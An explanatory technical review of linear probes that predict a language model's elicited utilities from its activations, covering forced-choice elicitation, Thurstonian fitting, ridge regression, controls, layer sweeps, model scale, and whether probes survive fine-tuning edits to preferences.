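# Linear probes for a language model's utilities before and after its preferences are edited

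## Forced choices, utilities and activations

When a user asks a large language model which of two things it prefers, the model will usually pick one, and its picks over many such questions are fairly consistent. Researchers summarise these picks by giving each option a number, called its utility, so that the model tends to pick the option with the higher number. Further training can change the model's picks, which raises the practical question of whether anything inside the model then shows the new preferences.

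A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates an option's utility from the numbers a model computes while reading a description of that option. If a probe built before the retraining still gave correct utilities afterwards, someone checking the model could track its preferences without asking it thousands of questions again. If the probe kept returning the old utilities, it would be worse than no probe, because its output would still look normal. Most of the direct evidence comes from two papers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models, trained probes to predict such utilities and edited the preferences of one model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on two open models and also tried old probes on fine-tuned ones.

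### Asking for a choice

Mazeika and colleagues use a prompt that introduces two options as observations about the state of the world. They then ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", list the options as A and B, and instruct the model to respond with only "A" or "B". Each option is an outcome description, a short text stating something that could be the case, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Researchers call this format forced choice. It leaves out "neither" and "it depends", which makes the answers easy to count, but a model with no preference must still produce a letter. Gilg and colleagues kept the format but used tasks as the options. Their model sees two requests, for example a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and chooses which one to complete.

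One answer is weak evidence, because chance enters into it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token accordingly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, build their whole method on this step. Suppose that "A" and "B" are the only live candidates and that the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random, stands at 1. The probability of "A" then depends only on the gap between two scores:

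P("A") = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of "A" − score of "B"))

A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Researchers can read the scores directly from an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. If a company hides the scores, researchers can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0 in most of their experiments, so eight answers for the kayak would put its probability at about 80%. Their 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, which is too many to ask about them all. They started with a random set of pairs and added more in rounds, favouring pairs whose utilities looked close and whose members had appeared in few comparisons.

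### Why researchers ask in both orders

The order of the options in a prompt can affect the answer. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. They interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to name a letter (Claude 3.5 Sonnet leans toward "B" in the same situation). They therefore average over the two orders, so such a pair counts as 50–50. Across a wide range of models, this averaging made the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting held-out choices.

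Averaging is sensible, but the interpretation goes further than the evidence. Suppose a model adds a constant to the score of "A", which is how Buchanan and Foster write position bias into their equations. The constant would decide near-ties but be outweighed by any large difference, which is the pattern with the car. Averaging would still help, since the constant favours an option in one order and counts against it in the other, but a large constant does not cancel cleanly. If the kayak's score is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being chosen without bias. Adding 3 to the score of "A" changes this to 98% when the kayak comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which makes a real preference look like near-indifference.

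Position effects of that size do occur. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of experiments on whether models favour text written by models, finds that the rate of picking the first-listed option ranged from 11% to 92% across 27 runs. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written, its pick depended on the order for 72% of the items. On the items where it picked the same text in both orders, it chose the model-written text 83% of the time, compared with 63% over all trials.

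In other studies, the order of the options does only slight damage. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political-science replications, swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, while an exact repeat of the question changed it in only 1.4%. The scores recovered from the two orders still correlated at 0.982. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that moving the options in a test of social bias switched the model between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of items, but a single fixed arrangement misstated the overall abstention rate by just 0.21 percentage points. So a set of utilities can be trustworthy as a whole even if single close comparisons are unreliable.

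Some of the bias may come from the letter that labels an option. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, separates a bias towards the token "A" from a bias towards whichever option comes first. It recommends permuting the options, because telling the model that their order is random does not remove the bias. If the first option is always labelled "A", swapping the two texts reverses both biases at once. Gilg and colleagues instead showed each pair in one randomly chosen order, which takes less compute. This keeps position from favouring any task on average, though it presumably makes the results for individual pairs noisier.

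### From choices to utilities

The model that turns choice probabilities into utilities dates from 1927. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always choose the same one. He supposed that each sample produces a value in the judge that fluctuates from occasion to occasion, and that the judge picks whichever is higher at the time. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, an option's utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the utilities of two options fluctuate independently. It follows that

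P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve lying below the point x standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 50%. An option's mean is its position on the utility scale, and its variance measures how inconsistent the choices about it are. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and "You receive $10" has a mean of 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The denominator is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.8), about 79%. If both variances were 2, the same means would give Φ(0.4), about 66%.

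Fitting finds the means and variances that make the observed choices most probable, and an option's fitted mean is its elicited utility. The fit can be poor. If a model chose x over y, y over z and z over x, no set of utilities could reproduce all three choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that the probability of such a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models they tested. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

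The choices determine the utilities only up to shift and scale. Adding 5 to every mean leaves all the differences unchanged, and doubling every mean while quadrupling every variance leaves the fraction inside Φ unchanged. Thurstone therefore used one item as the zero point and its spread as the unit. (A ranking alone would constrain the utilities even less, since any numbers in the right order would fit it, while choice probabilities also carry information about distances.) A utility of 1.3 before retraining and 0.9 after it therefore can't be interpreted on its own.

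Two measures get round this. The Pearson correlation between utilities u and v of the same options is

r = Σ(ui − ū)(vi − v̄) / √(Σ(ui − ū)² × Σ(vi − v̄)²)

where ū and v̄ are the averages. It equals 1 when one set is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one is the other turned upside down. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that both sets put in the same order, and guessing would score 50%. Researchers also use it to compare utilities with the choices themselves.

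Correlation (r) and pairwise accuracy can differ. If three options have utilities 1.0, 0.2 and −1.2 before an edit, and 0.2, 1.0 and −1.2 after it, pairwise accuracy is two out of three, but r is 0.74 because the lowest option is far below the others and has not moved. For someone who cares about the favourites, r can therefore understate an edit that reorders them but leaves the worst options at the bottom.

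### What a utility does not show

"Utility" and "preference" here refer to patterns of choice and leave open whether a model experiences anything. Gilg and colleagues, whose work is partly motivated by the welfare of AI systems, state that their experiments test neither consciousness nor welfare. Thurstone likewise left readers free to call the process underlying his human judges' responses psychical, neural, chemical or electrical.

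The pattern may also not extend far beyond the questions used to find it. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Directly urging the models to perform well produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect it. Mazeika and colleagues had found that utilities carried over to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The two results are compatible, since naming a favourite is much closer to a forced choice than writing a better essay is.

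Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, changed the question format while keeping the outcomes and models fixed. One of the five formats was the forced-choice prompt quoted above. In the five models with complete data, 87.6% of the variation between models' preferences changed with the format. Forced-choice utilities correlated at −0.29 and 0.01 with two formats in which the model collects points until a stated penalty makes it stop. This is a small single-author study from a research sprint, and Hung does not fully rule out a sign error behind the negative correlation. Still, the results are reason enough not to assume that a probe trained on forced-choice utilities also captures preferences measured in other formats.

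### Activations and linear probes

The model converts each token to a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token. Later tokens take in information from earlier ones, so the activation at the end of a description can reflect the whole description. Gilg and colleagues read activations at the token that closes the user's message.

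A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

With an activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.4, 0.1, −0.2) and a constant of 0.1, the prediction is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. The researcher fits the weights so that predictions come close to the elicited utilities of some options, then tests the probe on other options. On held-out tasks, the probes of Gilg and colleagues reached a correlation of about 0.867 on Gemma-3-27B and about 0.943 on Qwen-3.5-122B.

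A score like that shows that a weighted sum of the activation can extract information about the utilities, but not whether the model uses that information when it chooses. To test this, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's weight vector to the activations of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, a technique known as steering. On Gemma, the probability of choosing the steered task went from about 1% to about 99% as they moved the steering strength from one end of its range to the other. On Qwen, where the probe predicted utilities more accurately, none of the methods they tried produced a comparable swing. This may be partly because Qwen's architecture sends each token through only some of the network's components. The failure therefore doesn't prove that Qwen makes no use of the probe's direction, but it does show that a probe's accuracy is not enough to establish that the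 model uses the direction.

A preference edit changes a model's own weights, the numbers set by training, in order to change what the model prefers. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards the choices of a simulated citizen assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to preset levels of risk tolerance. Both results measure the edited models' answers. Fine-tuning also changes how a model computes its activations, while a probe fitted beforehand keeps the same weights. Such a probe might predict the new utilities, the old ones, or neither.

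## How a linear probe is fitted to a model's utilities

Fitting a probe requires a utility and an activation for each option. The utilities come from forced choices. To get the activations, researchers give the model each option alone, without asking about preferences. They then fit the probe's weights on some of the options and test them on the rest.

Each prompt presents only one option, so that the activation at its end can be matched to that option's utility. If a prompt compared two options, the activation would depend on both of them and on their order, and it would be unclear which option's utility it should predict. Presenting options singly also requires fewer runs of the model, since 500 outcomes need only 500 runs, compared with 124,750 for every pair. And because the prompt doesn't ask for a comparison, a successful probe shows that the activation contains information related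 to the model's choices even when the model has no options to choose between.

Mazeika et al. and Gilg et al. take the probe's targets from the model's own choices, so a preference edit changes what the probe ought to predict. Zou et al. (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, had earlier read what they called utility from activations by contrasting pleasant scenarios with unpleasant ones. But a model could represent a beach holiday as pleasant without tending to choose it.

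### Which token to read

Researchers have to choose which token and layer to read the activation from. They usually look at the end of the prompt, where activations can reflect the whole text. Gilg and colleagues tried three tokens at the boundary between the user's message and the reply: the marker that closes the message, the token that names the assistant as the next speaker, and the last token before the model begins to write. On Gemma, the held-out correlations for the three tokens were within 0.01 of one another, while an average over all the tokens of the task did noticeably worse. On Qwen, the closing marker did slightly worse than the two tokens after it. They therefore used the closing marker for Gemma and the last token for Qwen. They also chose the layer by its score on tasks outside the training set.

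Boundary tokens are the same in every prompt, so if the activations at the closing marker differ between two tasks, the difference must come from the preceding text. An average of the activations over the task's own tokens contains a lot of information about individual words, which probably makes the utility harder to extract.

There is some evidence that the model's choice itself passes through the closing marker. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma a pair of tasks in both orders, copied the marker's activations from one run into the other and let the model continue. The model changed its pick in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. Part of what they copied encoded only a position, roughly "take whatever is in slot B". In a smaller follow-up, copying changed the pick in about 84% of cases when the tasks stayed the same, and in about 31% when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. A probe trained on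 single tasks can't learn this positional part, because a single task has no slot.

### Fitting a mean and a variance

Mazeika and colleagues apply linear probes to each outcome's activation to get the mean and variance that the Thurstonian model needs. Each is a separate weighted sum of the activation, though in practice the variance also has to pass through a function that keeps it positive. From these, Thurstone's formula gives a predicted probability that the language model prefers one outcome to another, and the probe's score is the share of the language model's choices that it predicts correctly.

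The researchers' description of the training can be read in two ways. In the main text, the probes predict a Thurstonian mean and variance for each outcome. This suggests that the researchers first fitted the utilities and then trained the probes to reproduce the 500 means and 500 variances. A caption in the appendix instead describes utilities defined by the probes and trained on preference data, which suggests a single stage with no separate utilities to copy. The main text also contrasts the "parametric" probe with the "nonparametric" utilities. This favours the single-stage reading, because the nonparametric fit gives each outcome its own mean and variance, while the probe has to produce them all from shared weights.

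In the single-stage version, the weights are fitted directly to the model's choices. Suppose the current weights imply a 79% chance that the model chooses the kayak over the ten dollars. If the model actually chose the kayak half the time, training would adjust the weights to narrow the gap, which would also change the utilities of the other 498 outcomes. The constant b cancels because the formula uses only differences between means.

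The two versions would probably give similar probes if every utility were well measured, but they treat noise differently. The two-stage version uses an ordinary regression that counts each outcome equally, and an error in an outcome's utility becomes an error in the target. Outcomes that appear in more comparisons have more influence in the one-stage version. Anyone repeating the experiment on an edited model should use the same version before and after the edit, because a change of method could look like a change in the model.

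Test accuracy also depends on how the data are split. A held-out pair can consist of two outcomes that both appeared in training, each paired with something else, and a probe that had merely memorised those outcomes would do well on it. Holding out whole outcomes is a stricter test. Mazeika and colleagues also plot the highest test accuracy across layers, which slightly inflates the figures because the best of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

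### Ridge regression

Gilg and colleagues clearly use two stages. They fit the utilities first and then train the probe to reproduce them by ridge regression. Write X for a table of activations with one row per task and one column per entry, and μ for the list of fitted utilities. Subtracting the averages from both takes care of the constant. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(μi − w·xi)² + α Σ wj²

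The first sum penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises large weights. The researcher sets α, which determines how much the second counts. An exact formula gives the best weights:

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀμ

Here Xᵀμ measures how each entry of the activation varies with utility. XᵀX measures how the entries vary with one another, so that a hundred entries carrying the same information do not count a hundred times. I is a matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so adding αI adds α to each diagonal element of XᵀX.

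If activations have more entries than there are options, the formula fails without α, because XᵀX then has no inverse. For example, if the only option has the activation (1, 1) and a utility of 1, and the constant is ignored, the weights (1, 0) predict its utility exactly, but so do (0, 1) and (5, −4). For a new option with the activation (1, 0), these weights predict 1, 0 and 5, and the data don't determine which weights to use. Ridge regression with α = 1 spreads the weight evenly, giving (1/3, 1/3). Because α penalizes large weights, the prediction for the original option is 2/3 instead of 1, and this underestimate shrinks as α gets smaller.

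Real probes have the same problem on a larger scale. An activation in Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 entries, more than the 4,000 tasks Gilg and colleagues trained on, and Mazeika and colleagues had only 500 outcomes. With so few options, unregularised weights can usually reproduce any utilities, even random numbers, so a perfect fit on the training options is not evidence that the probe has found the model's utilities.

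Ridge regression shrinks weights proportionally more along directions in which activations barely differ between options, because only large weights could make use of those directions and the penalty suppresses large weights. Where activations differ a lot, small weights are enough to produce different predictions, so the penalty leaves them nearly unchanged. For each principal direction of the data, the method keeps s/(s + α) of the unregularised weight, where s is the sum of the squared activations along that direction. With α = 4,642, it keeps about 91% of the weight where s is 46,420 and about 9% where s is 464. Using this penalty means assuming that utility lies mostly along directions in which the options differ strongly.

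The strength of the penalty, α, hardly mattered on Gemma. Gilg and colleagues obtained validation correlations of 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862 with α at 1,000, 4,642 and 21,544. An earlier forum post on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, adds a step before fitting, which rescales every entry to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Without this step, the penalty would weigh less on entries with large values.

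Even a regularised probe needs to be tested on many options. With 15 test options, a worthless probe has a 5% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.51. With 1,000, it has the same chance of a correlation beyond ±0.06. The best of 20 unrelated, worthless probes would score about 0.5 on average on the same 15 options. Trying many layers, tokens and penalties inflates the best score in the same way, but less. Hung's comparison of question formats uses 15 outcomes, which may be enough to show that formats disagree but would be far too few to fit and test a probe.

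### Scores on new tasks

Gilg and colleagues drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections, which include real ChatGPT requests, competition maths and prompts that ask for harmful help. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the weights, 1,000 to choose α and 1,000 for the final test. They also measured the training and test utilities in separate runs, so the probe could not gain from errors shared between the two sets. The correlations already quoted, 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen, come from this design. (The main text and an appendix disagree on whether the held-out pool contained 1,000 or 4,000 tasks.)

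With 1,000 test tasks, sampling error on the Gemma figure is less than 0.02 either way. The set-up seems to matter more, because a sweep over layers in the same paper gives 0.825 for the same layer and token. Differences of a few hundredths between probes from different experiments therefore deserve little weight.

A probe's predictions can correlate highly with the utilities and still get many pairwise comparisons wrong. On Gemma, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a correlation of 0.86 and a pairwise accuracy of 77%. If both the predictions and the utilities followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.86 would put about 83% of random pairs in the same order. The lower accuracy may come from noise in the choices, or from testing on more pairs with similar utilities than random sampling would produce.

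### What the controls rule out

Gemma tends to choose maths and fiction and to avoid harmful requests, so a probe could predict its utilities fairly well by detecting the topic alone. If fine-tuning then lowered the model's utilities for maths tasks, such a probe would still give those tasks high scores.

To check for this, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained a probe on 13 of them and tested it on the one left out. They repeated this for every topic and pooled the predictions. The correlation fell from 0.867 to 0.834 on Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 on Qwen. A probe that had only learned a typical utility for each topic could not predict utilities this well, because it would have no value for a topic it hadn't been trained on. However, holding out topics doesn't exclude features that tasks in different topics share, such as length, difficulty or harmfulness, and these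 could still help the probe.

As a broader check, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, using the same utilities as targets. This model is a text encoder, which turns text into vectors for purposes such as search and makes no choices between tasks. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both predicted the utilities better than the encoder probe did, and by a wider margin on left-out topics, so they must use information that a linear probe can't get from this encoder's vectors.

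The forum post used a much smaller encoder, which reached only 0.35 on left-out topics, against 0.82 for Gemma's own activations. Part of that gap could be due to the encoder's quality, so the larger encoder in the later paper gives a fairer comparison. But the larger encoder's probe was fitted to the same utilities, and Gilg and colleagues accept that it may have picked up some evaluative structure. When they compared scores for harmful and benign requests at the end of the user's message, the encoder's probe separated the two groups better than the language model's own probe did.

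*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* contains one more control, which uses the pretrained version of Gemma, before its developers trained it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. A probe trained on this version's activations to predict the finished assistant's utilities scored 0.63 on left-out topics. The table compares the scores on left-out topics.

| Activations from | Utilities of | Correlation on left-out topics | Source |
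|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-122B | Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.872 | Gilg and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-27B | 0.834 | Gilg and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-27B | 0.82 | *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* |
| Pretrained Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-27B | 0.63 | *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* |
| Small text encoder | Gemma-3-27B | 0.35 | *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* |

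The gap between 0.82 and 0.63 suggests that assistant training adds information about utilities, or at least makes it easier to extract. The gap is widest on safety-related topics, maths and coding, which such training concentrates on. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model's probe used the final token of the prompt, while the assistant model's probe used a token at the start of the assistant's turn.

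For preference edits, the 0.63 is perhaps more interesting than the gap, because it shows that one model's activations can predict the utilities of a model with different weights and training. An edited model's activations might likewise still carry information about its old preferences. A probe that predicts the old utilities well would therefore not prove that the edited model still has those preferences.

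### More than one direction

Probes with different weights can score well on new tasks. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained and repeated the process. The correlation on ordinary held-out tasks barely fell, but the correlation on topics left out of training fell sharply after the first removal. They conclude that the later probes relied on features of particular topics. If so, testing on left-out topics is the better guide to whether a probe will work under changed conditions, though they did not test an edited model.

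Removing the first probe's direction while Gemma was choosing left 98–99% of its choices unchanged. According to Gilg and colleagues, the model may use other information to choose, or one direction among 5,376 may be too small a loss to matter.

The set of options also affects the weights. Leaving out each of the five task collections in turn and refitting everything produced utilities that correlated with the original ones at between 0.931 and 0.990. The probe directions changed more, with cosine similarities to the original direction between 0.705 and 0.959, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. So two probes fitted to the same unedited model and nearly the same utilities can point in noticeably different directions.

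The probe also responds to inputs that are not tasks. On 500 true and 500 false statements that both models could judge correctly, the average scores for true and false statements differed by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. Gilg and colleagues see this as a sign that the probe has found a more general sense of good and bad. It also means that a high score alone does not show that the model would choose what it has just processed.

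### Noise in the utilities

Even an ideal probe could not reach a correlation of 1, because its targets contain errors. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes three repeat measurements with different random seeds, each based on about 15 comparisons per task. The new utilities correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. Suppose that each measured utility is a true utility plus an independent error, and that the errors are equally large in every run. The correlation between two runs, R, is then the share of the measured variation that is real. A probe that knew the true utilities would correlate with one measured set at

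√R = √0.94 ≈ 0.97

The cap of 0.97 is higher than the 0.94 correlation between two runs because both runs contain random error, while an ideal probe adds none. Dividing an observed correlation by the cap estimates how well the probe would correlate with error-free utilities. For the forum post's probe, this gives 0.86 / 0.97, or about 0.89, so random error explains only a small part of its shortfall from a perfect correlation. For Qwen, the observed correlation of 0.943 implies that R is at least 0.943², or about 0.89, unless chance in the sample inflated the correlation.

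Repeat runs reveal only errors that vary between runs. If the question itself biases the model towards certain options, it does so in every run, so R stays high and the probe learns the bias too. Mazeika and colleagues looked for such effects by changing the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels of their question. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained strongly correlated across these changes, so superficial wording seems to do little harm, at least in those two models.

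In Hung's study, the forced-choice utilities did not agree with those from the point-collecting formats, but they correlated at 0.99 with those from a format in which the model predicts its own forced choice. Close agreement between two formats may therefore mean only that their questions are nearly the same.

Hung's variance estimates give a rough value for the cap. Differences between outcomes that all models and formats share account for 0.188 units of variance, differences specific to a model but common to all formats account for 0.028, and differences that depend on the format account for 0.509. The part common to all formats is thus 0.216 out of 0.725, or 30%. The square root of 0.30 is about 0.55, so even a perfect, noise-free probe of one format would correlate at only about 0.55 with the preferences common to all formats. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on 15 outcomes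 and five models, but it shows that a correlation of 0.9 with preferences measured in one format supports only a narrow claim.

Refusals add a different kind of noise. The forum post repeated the procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and obtained a held-out correlation of 0.915. The probe did poorly on safety-related topics, but it did better on them when they were left out of training than when they were included, the opposite of what poor generalisation would produce. The model had refused about 35% of harmful requests, and the post suggests that these refusals distorted the fitted utilities. An edit that changes how often a model refuses could therefore lower a probe's score by making the new utilities less reliable, even if the activations were as informative as before. Repeating the utility measurement on the edited model would show how much of a drop is due to less reliable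 utilities.

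## How readable utilities are in larger models and deeper layers

Linear probes predict the choices of large models better than those of small ones. Mazeika and colleagues showed this with three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained probes at different layers and reported the best accuracy for each model. Accuracy was near chance (50%) in the smallest model and rose with model size. In the largest model, it came close to the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

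The bar chart of these accuracies has no numerical labels, but a second chart indicates their rough range. It plots test error against layer depth for Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.3 70B. The error scale runs from 0.15 to 0.45, or 85% to 55% accuracy. Error falls with depth and is lower in the two large models than in the two small ones, so the size trend appears in both model families.

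The three Llama models come from different releases (3.2, 3.1 and 3.3), so they differ in training as well as size, and comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Reporting each model's best layer also favours models with more layers, but this effect is minor, even though the largest model has 80 layers and the smallest has 16. With 1,000 test pairs, each layer's accuracy would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Even if the errors at different layers were independent, chance would raise the best accuracy among 80 layers only about one point more than the best among 16.

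### Later results on other models

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026) applied the same approach to conversations instead of imagined outcomes. Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes the procedure while reviewing evidence for pleasure-like states in language models. Ren and colleagues put two transcripts into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They collected such answers from 56 models, using images and audio clips as well as conversations, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to them.

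Ren and colleagues also trained probes on the last token's activation in twelve open-weight models. Each probe predicted the mean and standard deviation of an experience's utility. According to Williams, the probes predicted choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probes achieved about 95% of the fitted utilities' improvement over chance.

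That is good evidence that probes can nearly match fitted utilities, because it covers twelve models and a new kind of option. But Williams gives only one pair of figures for all twelve models, so we can't tell from them whether the gap shrinks as models grow. Ren and colleagues conclude that the utilities are not merely an artefact of the text a model writes, but a probe could do well by detecting whether a conversation was friendly or hostile, which is plain from the transcript. Williams argues more broadly that current experiments do not separate pleasure-like states from preferences, value judgements or role-play.

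Probes also scored higher on the larger models in experiments with tasks as options. The probes of Gilg and colleagues predicted utilities better on Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma-3-27B, and the earlier forum post's score for GPT-OSS-120B lies between the two. But the three models come from three different developers and differ in many ways besides size. It also isn't clear that Qwen should count as larger than Gemma, since it uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for any one token. Qwen's lead over Gemma also shrinks from 0.076 to 0.038 on topics left out of training.

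### Layer by layer in Gemma

Gilg and colleagues fitted probes at 20 of Gemma's 62 layers, spread from 3% to 95% of the way through the network. The correlation between the probe's predictions and held-out utilities was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, then declined slowly until layer 59. The peak was 0.835 at layer 29 for the token that names the assistant, and 0.825 at layer 32 for the marker that closes the user's message.

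These figures come from a different data split than the headline correlation of 0.867, so the shape of the curve is more informative than its height. The same paper reports 0.874 for layer 23, and comparing the numbers directly would make that layer look better even though it comes before the plateau.

At layer 2, the probe's correlation of 0.6 means that it accounts for only 36% of the variation in utility (0.6 squared), compared with about 70% at the peak. After so few layers, the closing marker's activation probably reflects little more than the words of the task, which are enough to reveal its topic. The sweep over layers used ordinary held-out tasks, so it does not show how high the correlation would be on topics left out of training. Gilg and colleagues point out that the curve has no jump that would mark a layer at which a valuation first appears.

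The decline after layer 35 shows that utilities are not always more readable in deeper layers. Gemma's plateau lies at 42% to 56% of the network's depth, while Qwen's best layer was 38, about 79% of the way through. The best depth in one model is therefore a poor guide to the best depth in another, and anyone building a probe has to search for it in each model.

### Do probes at different layers agree?

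Probes at two layers could score equally well and still rely on different information. Gilg and colleagues checked this in two ways. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so the weights of a layer-30 probe and a layer-50 probe apply to the same positions in the vector. This makes it meaningful to compare their directions by cosine similarity:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| × |w₂|)

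From about layer 26 onward, the probes point in similar directions. Any two of these late-layer probes have a similarity of at least 0.5, and neighbouring ones at least 0.8, whereas two random directions in a 5,376-dimensional space would typically have a similarity within about 0.014 of zero. Moving to a neighbouring late layer changes the direction about as much as leaving out one of the task collections. Probes from layers 2 to 17 are loosely similar to one another but nearly perpendicular to the late ones.

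Cosine similarity can mislead, however, because it ignores how activations vary. Suppose two entries of the activation always have the same value. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet they give identical predictions for every option. In general, the correlation between the predictions of two probes on the same activations is

r = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of entries varies together. If Σ is far from uniform, probes with a low cosine similarity can agree closely.

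The second check avoids this problem. Gilg and colleagues applied the probe from each layer to the activations of every other layer and compared its predictions with the utilities. From layer 26 on, a borrowed probe did almost as well as the layer's own. Early probes did poorly on late activations, and late probes did poorly on early ones. (A borrowed probe may still need recalibrating before anyone can compare its numbers with those of the original.)

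Gilg and colleagues interpret both results as evidence of a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. Part of this stability may arise because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream remains there until a later layer cancels it. The late layers could therefore carry information about utility without using it.

The experiment in which Gilg and colleagues copied the closing marker's activation gives some support to this idea. Copying it at a single layer almost never changed Gemma's choice up to layer 24, changed it in more than half of cases from layer 28 to layer 34, and had almost no effect at layer 35. Probes can still extract utilities from that token at layer 59, well past the layers where changing it affects the choice. Steering the tasks' own tokens, by contrast, works best at layer 23, before the plateau begins.

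### Why larger models score higher

Mazeika and colleagues take the rise in probe scores with model size as evidence that large models contain representations of utility. But other things change as models grow, and each could raise a probe's score.

Probe scores depend partly on how consistent a model's choices are. Across the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, correlated at 0.873 with how decisive the choices were and at 0.756 with how well fitted utilities predicted held-out choices. The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's held-out choices correctly 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. No probe could have done better on the simulated model, whatever its activations contained. *AI Wellbeing* likewise reports that its separate measures of a model's wellbeing agree more closely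 in larger models. Small models may therefore give low probe scores simply because their choices are inconsistent.

Noise in a model's choices limits the accuracy of both its probe and its fitted utilities, so comparing the two removes much of this effect. In Mazeika and colleagues' results, the gap between them narrows as models get larger. The accuracy axis on their chart of fitted utilities starts at 65%, so even the weakest models shown seem to make partly predictable choices. If Llama-3.2-1B is among those models, noise alone does not explain why its probe stayed near chance. The comparison is imperfect because noisy choices also make a probe's training data less informative. A cleaner test would randomly flip some of the large model's choices until its utilities were as unreliable as the small model's, then refit its probe. Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Gilg and colleagues reports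 such a test.

Measurement noise in Gemma's utilities could account for at most about 38% of Qwen's lead over Gemma on familiar topics and 70% of it on left-out ones. This rough estimate relies on the forum post's repeat measurements, which imply that a Gemma probe can score at most √0.94. If Qwen's utilities contained no error and the two models' activations were equally informative, Gemma's probe would score √0.94 times as much as Qwen's, which is 0.914 on familiar topics and 0.845 on left-out ones. It actually scored 0.867 and 0.834. The estimate assumes that the later paper measured Gemma's utilities about as reliably as the forum post did.

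Larger models also have longer activations, so a probe has more entries to combine. An activation has 2,048 entries in Llama-3.2-1B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B. A shortage of entries probably doesn't limit the probe on the smallest model, because 2,048 entries already outnumber the 500 outcomes. Additional entries would therefore help only if they contained information that carries over to new pairs or new outcomes.

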